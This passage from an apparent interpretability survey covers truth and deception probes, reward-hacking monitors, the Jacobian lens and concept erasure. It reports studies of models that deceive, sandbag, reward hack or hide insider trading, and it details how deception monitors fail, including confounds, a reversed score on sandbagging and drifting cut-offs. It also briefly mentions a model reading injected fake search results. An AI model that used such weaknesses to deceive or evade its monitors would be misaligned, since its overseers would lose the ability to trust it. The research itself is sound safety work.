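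On COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first followed whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of thirty CCS probes. The method shows that there is more than one candidate direction, but someone still has to look at examples or labels to decide which one represents truth. Other fixes have the same limit. Schouten and Bloem describe one by Laurito and colleagues that groups similar activations and standardises each group separately. This removes prominent distractions, but the beliefs of a character in the text can be just as consistent as what the model treats as true, so no consistency condition can tell the two apart.

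### Honest and deceptive instructions

A model can state a falsehood by mistake, so a monitor for deception needs more than a truth probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the standard recipe for a deception probe in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the recipe uses two prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" who makes statements about the world. The researchers then fill in the same factual statement as the model's answer in both cases and fit a logistic regression to the activations on the answer's tokens. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe is trained mostly on activations from before the answer asserts a specific fact.

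The probe scored AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios very unlike its training data. In one, a simulated stock trader conceals that it acted on an insider tip, and another involves sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B and reported an AUROC of 0.963 on role-played scenarios. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of 1,000 ordinary requests, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers, which matches the original result.

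Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe's success depends heavily on the instructions used to train it. They wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the pair accounted for 71.0%.

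With the original pair, the AUROC in Gemma averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. It was 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 for sandbagging, and 0.374 on a part of the honesty benchmark MASK in which the model knows the facts but is under pressure to misstate them. Using the single pair that did best on a validation set raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from sixteen that were each written for one type of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797. On the MASK questions, a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

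The 0.797 is too high an estimate for new data, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each pair by its score on the dataset they report. To check this, they chose the pair on one half of a dataset and ranked all sixteen pairs on the other half. The chosen pair came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so a good part of the advantage is real. They also generated test data for each type of deception. The matching probe was among the best three in eight of the sixteen cases, compared with about three by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but the types overlap.

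The experiment doesn't establish that the probes detect the intent to deceive, although Natarajan and colleagues take the dominance of the instructions as evidence that they do. Only the instructions differ between the two classes of training examples, so changing them changes the labels, as with Noël's wrappers for test awareness, while changing the facts alters both classes equally. The instructions would therefore have dominated whether the probes detected intent or some other feature of the instructions.

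In one of their examples, the prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to stress the company's commitment to safety. A customer then asks whether Boeing knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may be reacting to another feature, an honest answer where the role calls for a lie.

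### Lying and following instructions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests that suspicion on a larger scale. Three models answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because the false answers all followed character prompts and the true ones followed the assistant prompt, a probe could separate them by the prompts alone. In a second version, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, but the false answer was then also the one the prompt called for.

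They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a value near 1 means the probe scores true answers as more truthful than false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
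|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The study's own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every one of these probes would have passed on the first column alone. The second column shows that two of them had relied on the prompt or on something that goes with it. The third shows that none of the earlier probes in the table ranks truth above obedience when the two conflict. These probes may still respond to truth, because a direction can combine two features, as with t_G and t_P, and the stronger feature determines the ranking when the two conflict.

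The study's own probe was trained on true and false statements, negated statements, and questions with an instruction to always answer incorrectly. In that last group, the correct answer disobeys the prompt, so obedience can't be a proxy for truth. The perfect score in the last column follows almost directly from this training. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no characters, although the prompt calls for the false answer in both situations. Other confounds may remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on answers with the same character prompt.

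### New styles and new kinds of deception

The style of a text can have an equally large effect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean test data but collapsed when the style of the texts changed. When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983. The first probes therefore failed because their training data were too uniform, and a linear function was enough once the data varied. Kumar also removed the part of the signal explained by the model's uncertainty about its next token. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes were not measuring only that uncertainty.

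Recovery on a new style is an easier test than transfer to a new kind of deception, where Kumar's probes still failed. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post, gives 0.147 as Kumar's lowest score between datasets and reports a similar reversal. Probes trained on role-played deception scored between about 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging in all five results, so a monitor trained this way would rate honest answers as more suspicious than sandbagged ones. Multiplying the probes' outputs by −1 would raise the results to between 0.73 and 0.84, but the post notes that one needs labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the sign is wrong.

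Kumar attributes the failures to the geometry of the signal, which is spread over several dimensions. A single dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, and the probes needed at least five to recover the signal. A linear probe reads one direction, but that direction can combine many weak components, and a combination that works for one kind of deception may fail for another. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tried to pick out the components that carry over. A language model rated each principal component by whether its highest- and lowest-scoring texts suggested a general contrast between honesty and deception. Probes limited to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable selection on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

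More flexible detectors also transfer poorly. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog had open models tell lies in twelve settings, then fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but the AUROC was only about 0.70–0.75 on new types. The models had told these lies themselves, so artificial training examples can't fully explain the poor transfer.

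### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a monitor for it. The researchers computed a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples and applied it to much longer runs by AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks. They report that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

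To show that the direction represents a real concept, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages with the highest scores. One is about computers built to do well on speed tests rather than in real use, and another is about a program that cheated by hiding information in images. Neither involves the synthetic code tasks, so the direction is more general than the prompts used to elicit it. But both passages describe cheating, and an agent can discuss cheating without doing it. A useful diagnostic prompt would contain a run in which an agent notices the hidden tests, says so, and then solves the task properly.

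This distinction matters because Goodfire's examples of hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying solutions from memory. If the labels count such reasoning as hacking, a direction for talk about tests would match them even when the agent goes on to do honest work. High rates of hacking also make high accuracy easy to reach. Where 96% of runs contain hacking, a probe that flags every run is right 96% of the time, so the false-alarm rate on honest runs matters most.

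### What should count as deception

A researcher can look up whether Hanoi is in Poland, but not whether a model gave a false answer deliberately. The same false sentence can come from an error, a role that the user asked for, or an attempt to mislead, and asking the model which it was requires trusting it to answer honestly. Each study therefore trains its probe on a substitute for known cases of deception, and the probe learns to detect that substitute.

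Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues label examples by the instruction given, which can mark text as deceptive when it deceives nobody. In the examples that Natarajan and colleagues give, the "deceptive person" starts to state a true fact about whales. Labelling by factual correctness instead counts honest mistakes as deception and misses misleading truths. Berger (2026) examines such truths in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

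*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares an answer with the model's "default belief". The researchers ask each question five times with an ordinary assistant prompt, keep the questions the model answers correctly, and count any later answer that contradicts the correct one as a lie. This definition includes false statements the model makes while playing a role. The researchers chose it for safety reasons, since a user who reads that the moon landing was staged is misinformed whatever the model's reason for writing it. MASK comes closer to measuring intention by asking for the model's view separately and then adding pressure to misstate it. If the answer changes, the pressure caused the change, though the model may still be playing a role.

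Other studies have a judge label the behaviour. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed recordings of runs by a different model, Gemini. GLM's activations could therefore contain only what a reader can infer from the transcript. The result shows that a probe can recognise text that a judge would call falsified, which is useful for an audit but doesn't measure the deceiver's intentions.

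What a probe treats as true depends partly on how its training data is labelled. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* added statements that are neither true nor false to the training data of probes for sixteen open models and varied how it labelled them. The probes' boundaries moved, most for claims about things the models had probably never encountered. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. For internal deception, *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, another forum post, concludes that researchers can't properly evaluate probes until they have better ways to study either models' mechanisms or their behaviour. Until then, a paper should state which substitute it used, and readers should take the AUROC as a measure of how well the probe detects that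 substitute.

### Resetting the cut-off

A probe that still ranks new material well may need a new cut-off, like Tsatsos's harm probes on retrained models. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones. A cut-off of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers and catches 75% of deceptive ones. If a new kind of conversation raises all scores by 1, the AUROC stays at 0.98, but the same cut-off now flags 9% of honest answers. If it lowers all scores by 1, the cut-off catches only 37% of deceptive answers.

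Researchers often centre each new dataset before they test a truth probe, which hides this problem. Marks and Tegmark always do so, and Bürger and colleagues do it for each topic in their main comparison of the two directions. Centring needs no labels, but it needs a whole batch of similar statements, and it works best when half of them are true. In that case, Bürger and colleagues' formula puts true statements at +1 and false ones at −1, in units of t_G. If 90% are true, the mean rises to +0.8, so centring moves the true statements to +0.2 and the false ones to −1.8. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a cut-off at zero would then label 34% of the true statements false, compared with 2% in the balanced set.

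The remedy is to set the cut-off using honest material from the place where the monitor will run, and to repeat this whenever the model, the prompts or the users change. This takes many examples, because even when 10 of 1,000 ordinary requests exceed the cut-off, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the rate really is 1%, most alarms will be false when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, the probe in the example catches 75 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Training can also change a model so that a probe becomes less accurate, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates.

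## Prompts that need a concept without naming it

Researchers can write a question that is hard to answer without a particular concept, so they know which concept to look for in the activations. They have no such reference for whether a model meant to deceive. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has the answer 8, and the obvious way to reach it is to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a readout that shows it can't have copied it from the text. The scenarios in the emotion study also left their concept unnamed, but a two-step question adds a second check, because a different intermediate concept leads to a different answer.

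### From spider to ant

The spider question comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They gave the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered 8. They read the model's activations with a new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to output them. "Spider" appeared in the readout at intermediate layers.

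The researchers then swapped spider for ant. The J-lens supplies a direction for each word, so an activation has a coordinate for "spider" and another for "ant". If these are 4 and 1, the swap makes them 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When the researchers did this at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Any large disturbance might have made the model abandon 8, but only a change of animal would lead us to expect 6. The replacement animal therefore needs a different number of legs. A scorpion also has eight, so swapping it in would not change the expected answer.

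On 50 such questions, each with a random replacement from the same category, the answer that matched the new concept became the top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, in different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first.

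### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the last layer's vector by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. It works only if the earlier layer stores a concept along roughly the same direction as the last layer.

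The J-lens first translates the activation into the last layer's coordinates:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over many texts and all positions t′ ≥ t,

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry measures how much one number in the final vector at position t′ changes when one number in the layer-ℓ vector at position t changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens to remove effects specific to one context. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model might say some time after the current token. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

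Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "Tuesday". A middle layer stores spiders in the second number, and later layers move them to the first. For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "Tuesday" a score of 3. If J_ℓ swaps the two numbers, the J-lens scores (3, 0) instead and ranks "spider" first.

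For a single word, the J-lens is nearly a linear probe, because its score, apart from the rescaling, is the product of the activation with one row of W_U J_ℓ. A trained probe gets its weights from labelled prompts, so they reflect whatever correlates with the label, including confounds, and the probe measures only the concept the researcher chose beforehand. The J-lens needs no labels. Its weights reflect how a change in the activation would affect the words the model outputs, and it can turn up words nobody thought to look for.

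A probe's AUROC also compares one concept across many texts, while a lens compares many words within one activation, so a word can rank high on one prompt because it ranks high on all of them. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post, found that a bias in the model's final step, which affects both lenses, correlates at about 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Before treating a high rank for "spider" as evidence of the concept, one should check how often the word reaches the top ten on prompts unrelated to spiders.

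Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two-step facts. Both did better than the tuned lens, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced as a less brittle alternative to the logit lens. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer that predicts the model's final output, which makes it worse at showing intermediate concepts. On a prompt that leads through "Mars" to the answer "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

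The J-lens may not do better on every model or measure. The forum post reports that on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, it scored worse than the logit lens at all eleven layers tested. In Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so the ranking depends on whether a test measures finding intermediate steps or predicting the output. Even in Claude, the J-lens's readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switched to the upcoming token.

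### One passage, two questions

A concept can guide the model's output without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by placing one of two questions before the same passage. For one, the model had to predict the next word, which requires sensitivity to some property of the text, such as its tense. For the other, it had to name the property. They counted the positions in the passage where the property's label was among the top ten words in the J-lens. Because the passage was identical and came after the question, any difference in the counts had to come from the question.

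In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model output "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and related labels appeared at three positions. Another passage called for the past tense. "Past" never appeared under the prediction question, but it did when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more passages, on dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, showed the same pattern. The label appeared at few or no positions until the question asked for it. The predicted words always fitted the property. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

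A trained probe detects what the J-lens misses in these cases. For tense and three other properties, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between texts with and without the property, then removed the part that J-lens directions could express. Real past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. The opposite also happened when the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. This raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations but barely changed the Python-code probe's score.

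A null readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. Suppose a lens shows a concept in 40% of the cases where the model has it, and never otherwise. Someone who gave the concept a 50% chance of being present should lower that only to 37.5% after a null readout. The paired questions suggest that the detection rate may be closer to zero for properties the model uses without having to name them. The J-lens also misses concepts because it has directions only for single tokens and reads early layers poorly. After a null result, it makes sense to try a trained probe, look for synonyms and fragments of the word, and ask a question that requires the label. If the label appears only in response to that question, this shows that the model can produce it on request, not that the model used it before.

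### Mentioning the concept is enough

The design depends on keeping the concept's name out of the whole context, including the instructions. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence about a crookedly hung painting while the prompt told them to concentrate on an unrelated target, such as citrus fruits or a sum. They read the J-lens at the copied words. Without any instruction, the target almost never appeared. It often appeared both when the prompt told the model to focus on it and when the prompt only mentioned it, and the instruction to focus added only a modest amount over the mention.

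When the model was told "do not think about" the target, the target appeared in the readout about as often as when it was merely mentioned. It appeared much less often, though still sometimes, when the model was told it was irrelevant to the task. A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, didn't follow this pattern.

This complicates the Python experiment. Its instruction contains the word "Python", so some of the rise in the lens may be due to the mention rather than to imagining. Diagnostic prompts for other concepts can have the same problem. For example, telling the model "this is not a test" is a poor control for test awareness because it puts "test" into the context. An answer option or worked example that contains the word could do the same.

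### Concepts that take several tokens

The J-lens has no single direction for "black hole", only separate ones for "black" and "hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method and a benchmark for such concepts. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of incomplete sentences, each describing a concept of two to four tokens without naming it. For example, to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model should infer "black hole" and answer "event horizon". The sentences in a pair need the same kind of fact about different concepts, so replacing one concept with the other in the model's activations should change the answer to the one that completes the other sentence.

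Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, works in two stages. First, it takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens as possible first words and has the model complete each one with the original sentence in view. Then it puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep the concept in mind, followed by a sentence about Paris. The candidate's direction is the average activation on that sentence minus a baseline. The method ranks candidates and single tokens together by how well they match the activation under study. To check the second stage, Gong and colleagues split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Of 500 J-lens directions, the original word's was the closest to the resulting direction in at least 98% of cases.

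Across five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the full method ranked the right concept in the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average. The R-lens variant raised this to 54.5%. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes the R-lens as the same average computed with a modified backward pass. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidate list themselves, both versions ranked it in the top ten in at least 80% of cases in every model. Most failures therefore occur because the right concept is missing from the candidate list, which is another reason a null result does not show that the model lacks the concept.

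The higher figure also needs care, because a concept counts as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer in a band that spans more than half the model in every case. Shuffling the rankings gave less than 0.5%, so luck doesn't explain the figure. But some concepts may rank high merely because they are related to the words in the sentence, and the shuffle can't rule this out because it removes that advantage too.

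Gong and colleagues also tested how much the form of the request matters. They took the 1,518 sentences that fitted a strict template and rewrote each in three forms, keeping the description, relation and answer the same. The first form is a question. The second gives the description and then asks for the fact. The third tells the model to identify the fact from a description on the next line. All three end with a request for only the answer. The table shows how often the J-lens version ranked the concept in the top ten.

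| Form | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 30.6% | 56.3% | 0.3% |
| Description first | 33.3% | 53.2% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to identify the fact | 43.1% | 43.0% | 1.5% |

Gemma's intermediate concepts look much easier to read than Llama's with the question form, but equally easy with the instruction form. The form that works best for one model works worst for the other. Noël found the same kind of interaction between model and wording for test awareness, but here the right concept is known. The method finds almost none of Qwen's concepts with these prompts, although it had found 31.5% in the full set of incomplete sentences. Even the first token of the concept reached Qwen's top ten in only 3 to 19% of cases. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the concept under these prompts. Qwen could also form it in a way the lens doesn't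 capture, and the readout alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Associations, shortcuts and simple questions

A prompt that omits the word "spider" can still suggest spiders through related words. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a list whose first word was "shark", the readout after that word already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". "Spins webs" could bring up "spider" in the same way, whether or not the model needs the animal to answer. A control prompt could keep the description but ask a question that doesn't depend on the animal, such as how many pages there are in a 300-page book about the animal that spins webs. If "spider" ranks just as high there, its appearance in the original readout is weak evidence of how the model found the number of legs.

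Gong and colleagues kept the list of candidates fixed and replaced the activation with the one from the paired sentence, which moved the ranking towards the other concept. The ranking therefore depends on the activation and not just on the candidates. But the two sentences also contain different descriptive words, so associations with those words could produce the same shift.

The model may also skip the middle step. Texts about web-spinning animals often mention eight legs, and a model could learn to connect the two directly. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts their sentences imply are "not guaranteed to be represented" in the model's computation. Swapping concepts is a better test than reading them, but it isn't conclusive. In their experiments, replacing one concept with its partner brought the partner's answer into the top ten in 28 to 60% of trials with the J-lens version.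 Adding the partner while leaving the original in place did so nearly as often, in 20 to 58%. A model can evidently respond to an added concept even if it had taken a shortcut before. Deleting the original concept is more informative. The correct answer then stayed in the top ten in only 30 to 43% of trials, compared with 89.6 to 97.4% after adding a random direction of matched size.

Arithmetic makes shortcuts less likely, because the prompt can use numbers that the model has probably never seen together. Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly with 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 came last. Association with the numbers in the prompt might produce all three, but wouldn't explain why they appear in the order of the calculation.

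These prompts are also much simpler than the material probes have to work on. Each is a sentence long, with one right answer and an intermediate concept that the researcher knows in advance. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' longer examples, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its reply. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. This would plausibly explain the reply, but there is no right answer, like the number of legs, to check the explanation against.

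## Testing whether the model needs the direction: removing it

Removing a concept from the activations reliably tests whether the model relies on it only if the removal deletes the whole concept and nothing else, which is difficult. If a copy of the concept remains, the model can keep using it, so an important concept can look useless. Deleting other information can also hurt the model's performance, which can make it seem to rely on a concept it doesn't use.

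### Projecting out one direction

The simplest removal subtracts an activation's component along one direction. For a direction v of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The toy probe for false statements had weights (2, −1, 2). Dividing them by their length, 3, gives v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). "Paris is the capital of Italy" had the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1), whose component along v is 1 − 1/6 + 2/3 = 1.5. Subtracting 1.5v = (1, −0.5, 1) leaves (0.5, 1, 0), and the weighted sum is now 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0. Removing the component along v from any other activation also makes its weighted sum 0, so this probe now gives every statement the same score.

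Another probe might still be able to detect the concept after the direction is removed. In the earlier two-channel example, channel 1 held a signal plus noise and channel 2 held only the noise, so a signal of 1 and noise of 3 gave the activation (4, 3). The table compares three ways of removing the concept.

| Method | (4, 3) becomes | Accuracy of a newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe's direction, (1, −1) | (3.5, 3.5) | 60% |
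| Project out the difference of means, (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 50% |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | 50% |

Projecting out the probe's direction leaves each channel with half of the signal. Projecting out the difference of means removes the whole signal, but also the noise in channel 1, which the model might need for something else. LEACE subtracts only the signal.

### Nullspace projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection repeats the first method, fitting a probe, projecting out its direction, and fitting a new probe to what remains, until no linear probe does better than guessing. The name comes from a probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. In the two-channel example, the second probe has the direction (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves (0, 0), which removes all other information along with the concept.

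LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula in *LEACE* (2023) reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d,

where μ is the mean activation, d = m₁ − m₀ is the difference of means, and w = C⁻¹d is the least-squares probe. The method measures the concept with the probe and subtracts it along the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. For the activation (4, 3), w is proportional to (1, −1) and d = (2, 0), so the fraction is 1/2 and LEACE subtracts (1, 0).

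The method comes with a proof that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, on logistic loss or any other convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. In the example, that change is 1, compared with 5 for projecting out the difference of means. Erasing a concept with k categories removes at most k − 1 directions from the activations.

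The guarantee covers only linear predictors on the data used for fitting, so a later layer may still recover the concept nonlinearly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee also doesn't force the AUROC to 0.5. Suppose three texts with the concept score −1, −1 and 2, and three without it all score 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, but the texts without the concept score higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1/3.

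### Early results: tense and amnesic probing

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that models can encode properties they don't need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense, which would score 50% by guessing, still reached 82.8% accuracy on one network, compared with 82.9% when the same network had trained on an equal number of sentences with mixed tenses.

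Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%. In a separate artificial task, networks even encoded whether a string contained a letter that the researchers had inserted at random. These networks predate transformers, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the figures don't apply to linear probes on current models. The explanation still applies, because a residual stream also carries information forward from the input.

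In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses six linguistic properties by removing them from its final layer with iterative nullspace projection. They measured how often the model still predicted the right word and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. The unmodified model was right 94% of the time because it could see the word it had to predict.

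| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
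| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information didn't hurt the model's word prediction. Of the six properties tested, grammatical relations were the hardest to decode, but removing them hurt word prediction the most. Across all six, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (an absolute value of about 0.09).

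Six properties are too few to rule out even a strong correlation, and the effects are hard to compare because removing a property with more categories deletes more directions. Removing grammatical relations deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so removing random directions unsurprisingly did almost as much damage. The result for phrases also applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers, predictions got slightly worse.

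Their best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech comes from the errors it made. With the words hidden, removing information about basic parts of speech from the activations lowered BERT's accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of". Among 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. General damage to the activations wouldn't obviously cause this confusion.

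Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with visible words for three of the properties. The table gives the share of words that BERT predicted correctly. The number after the slash is the share after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Nullspace projection | LEACE |
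|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage, because LEACE removed at most 45 directions, while nullspace projection removed up to 779. BERT's final layer therefore uses these properties, but much less than the original figures suggest. Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points rather than 87.

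### When removal has no effect

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the concept may still be in the activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that stores the same yes-or-no value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy and the model uses the second, projecting out the probe's direction makes the probe fail, but the model still works. If both use the first copy, the model fails too, even though the second copy still holds the value.

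Jiang trained small networks on tasks with a known internal state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On this task and a second one that requires tracking permutations, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction. But a new probe fitted after the removal did as well as the old one. In one network, the new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 for the old one.

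When Jiang used nullspace projection to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, the networks lost 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. So the networks needed the information that had looked unimportant. Part of this result was almost inevitable, though, because in most of these cases Jiang removed the right answer from the last layer, just before the network had to output it. In one run, the network still solved the task after the new probe's accuracy had fallen to chance, so the probe must have missed information that the output step could use.

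The results also held in two small pretrained models. Pythia-160M lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task, and Mamba-130M lost 89%. Only 4 of the 16 runs on these models removed the information completely within the limit of 256 directions.

Refitting a probe after the removal checks for leftover copies and takes little compute. Comparing the variance along the removed direction with the variance along random ones is also useful. In the pretrained Mamba model, the probe's direction for the odd-or-even task had no more variance than a random direction, so removing it barely changed the activations. Emneby and colleagues found the same problem with least squares.

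Later layers can also restore a concept. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about basic parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces or from other words in the sentence.

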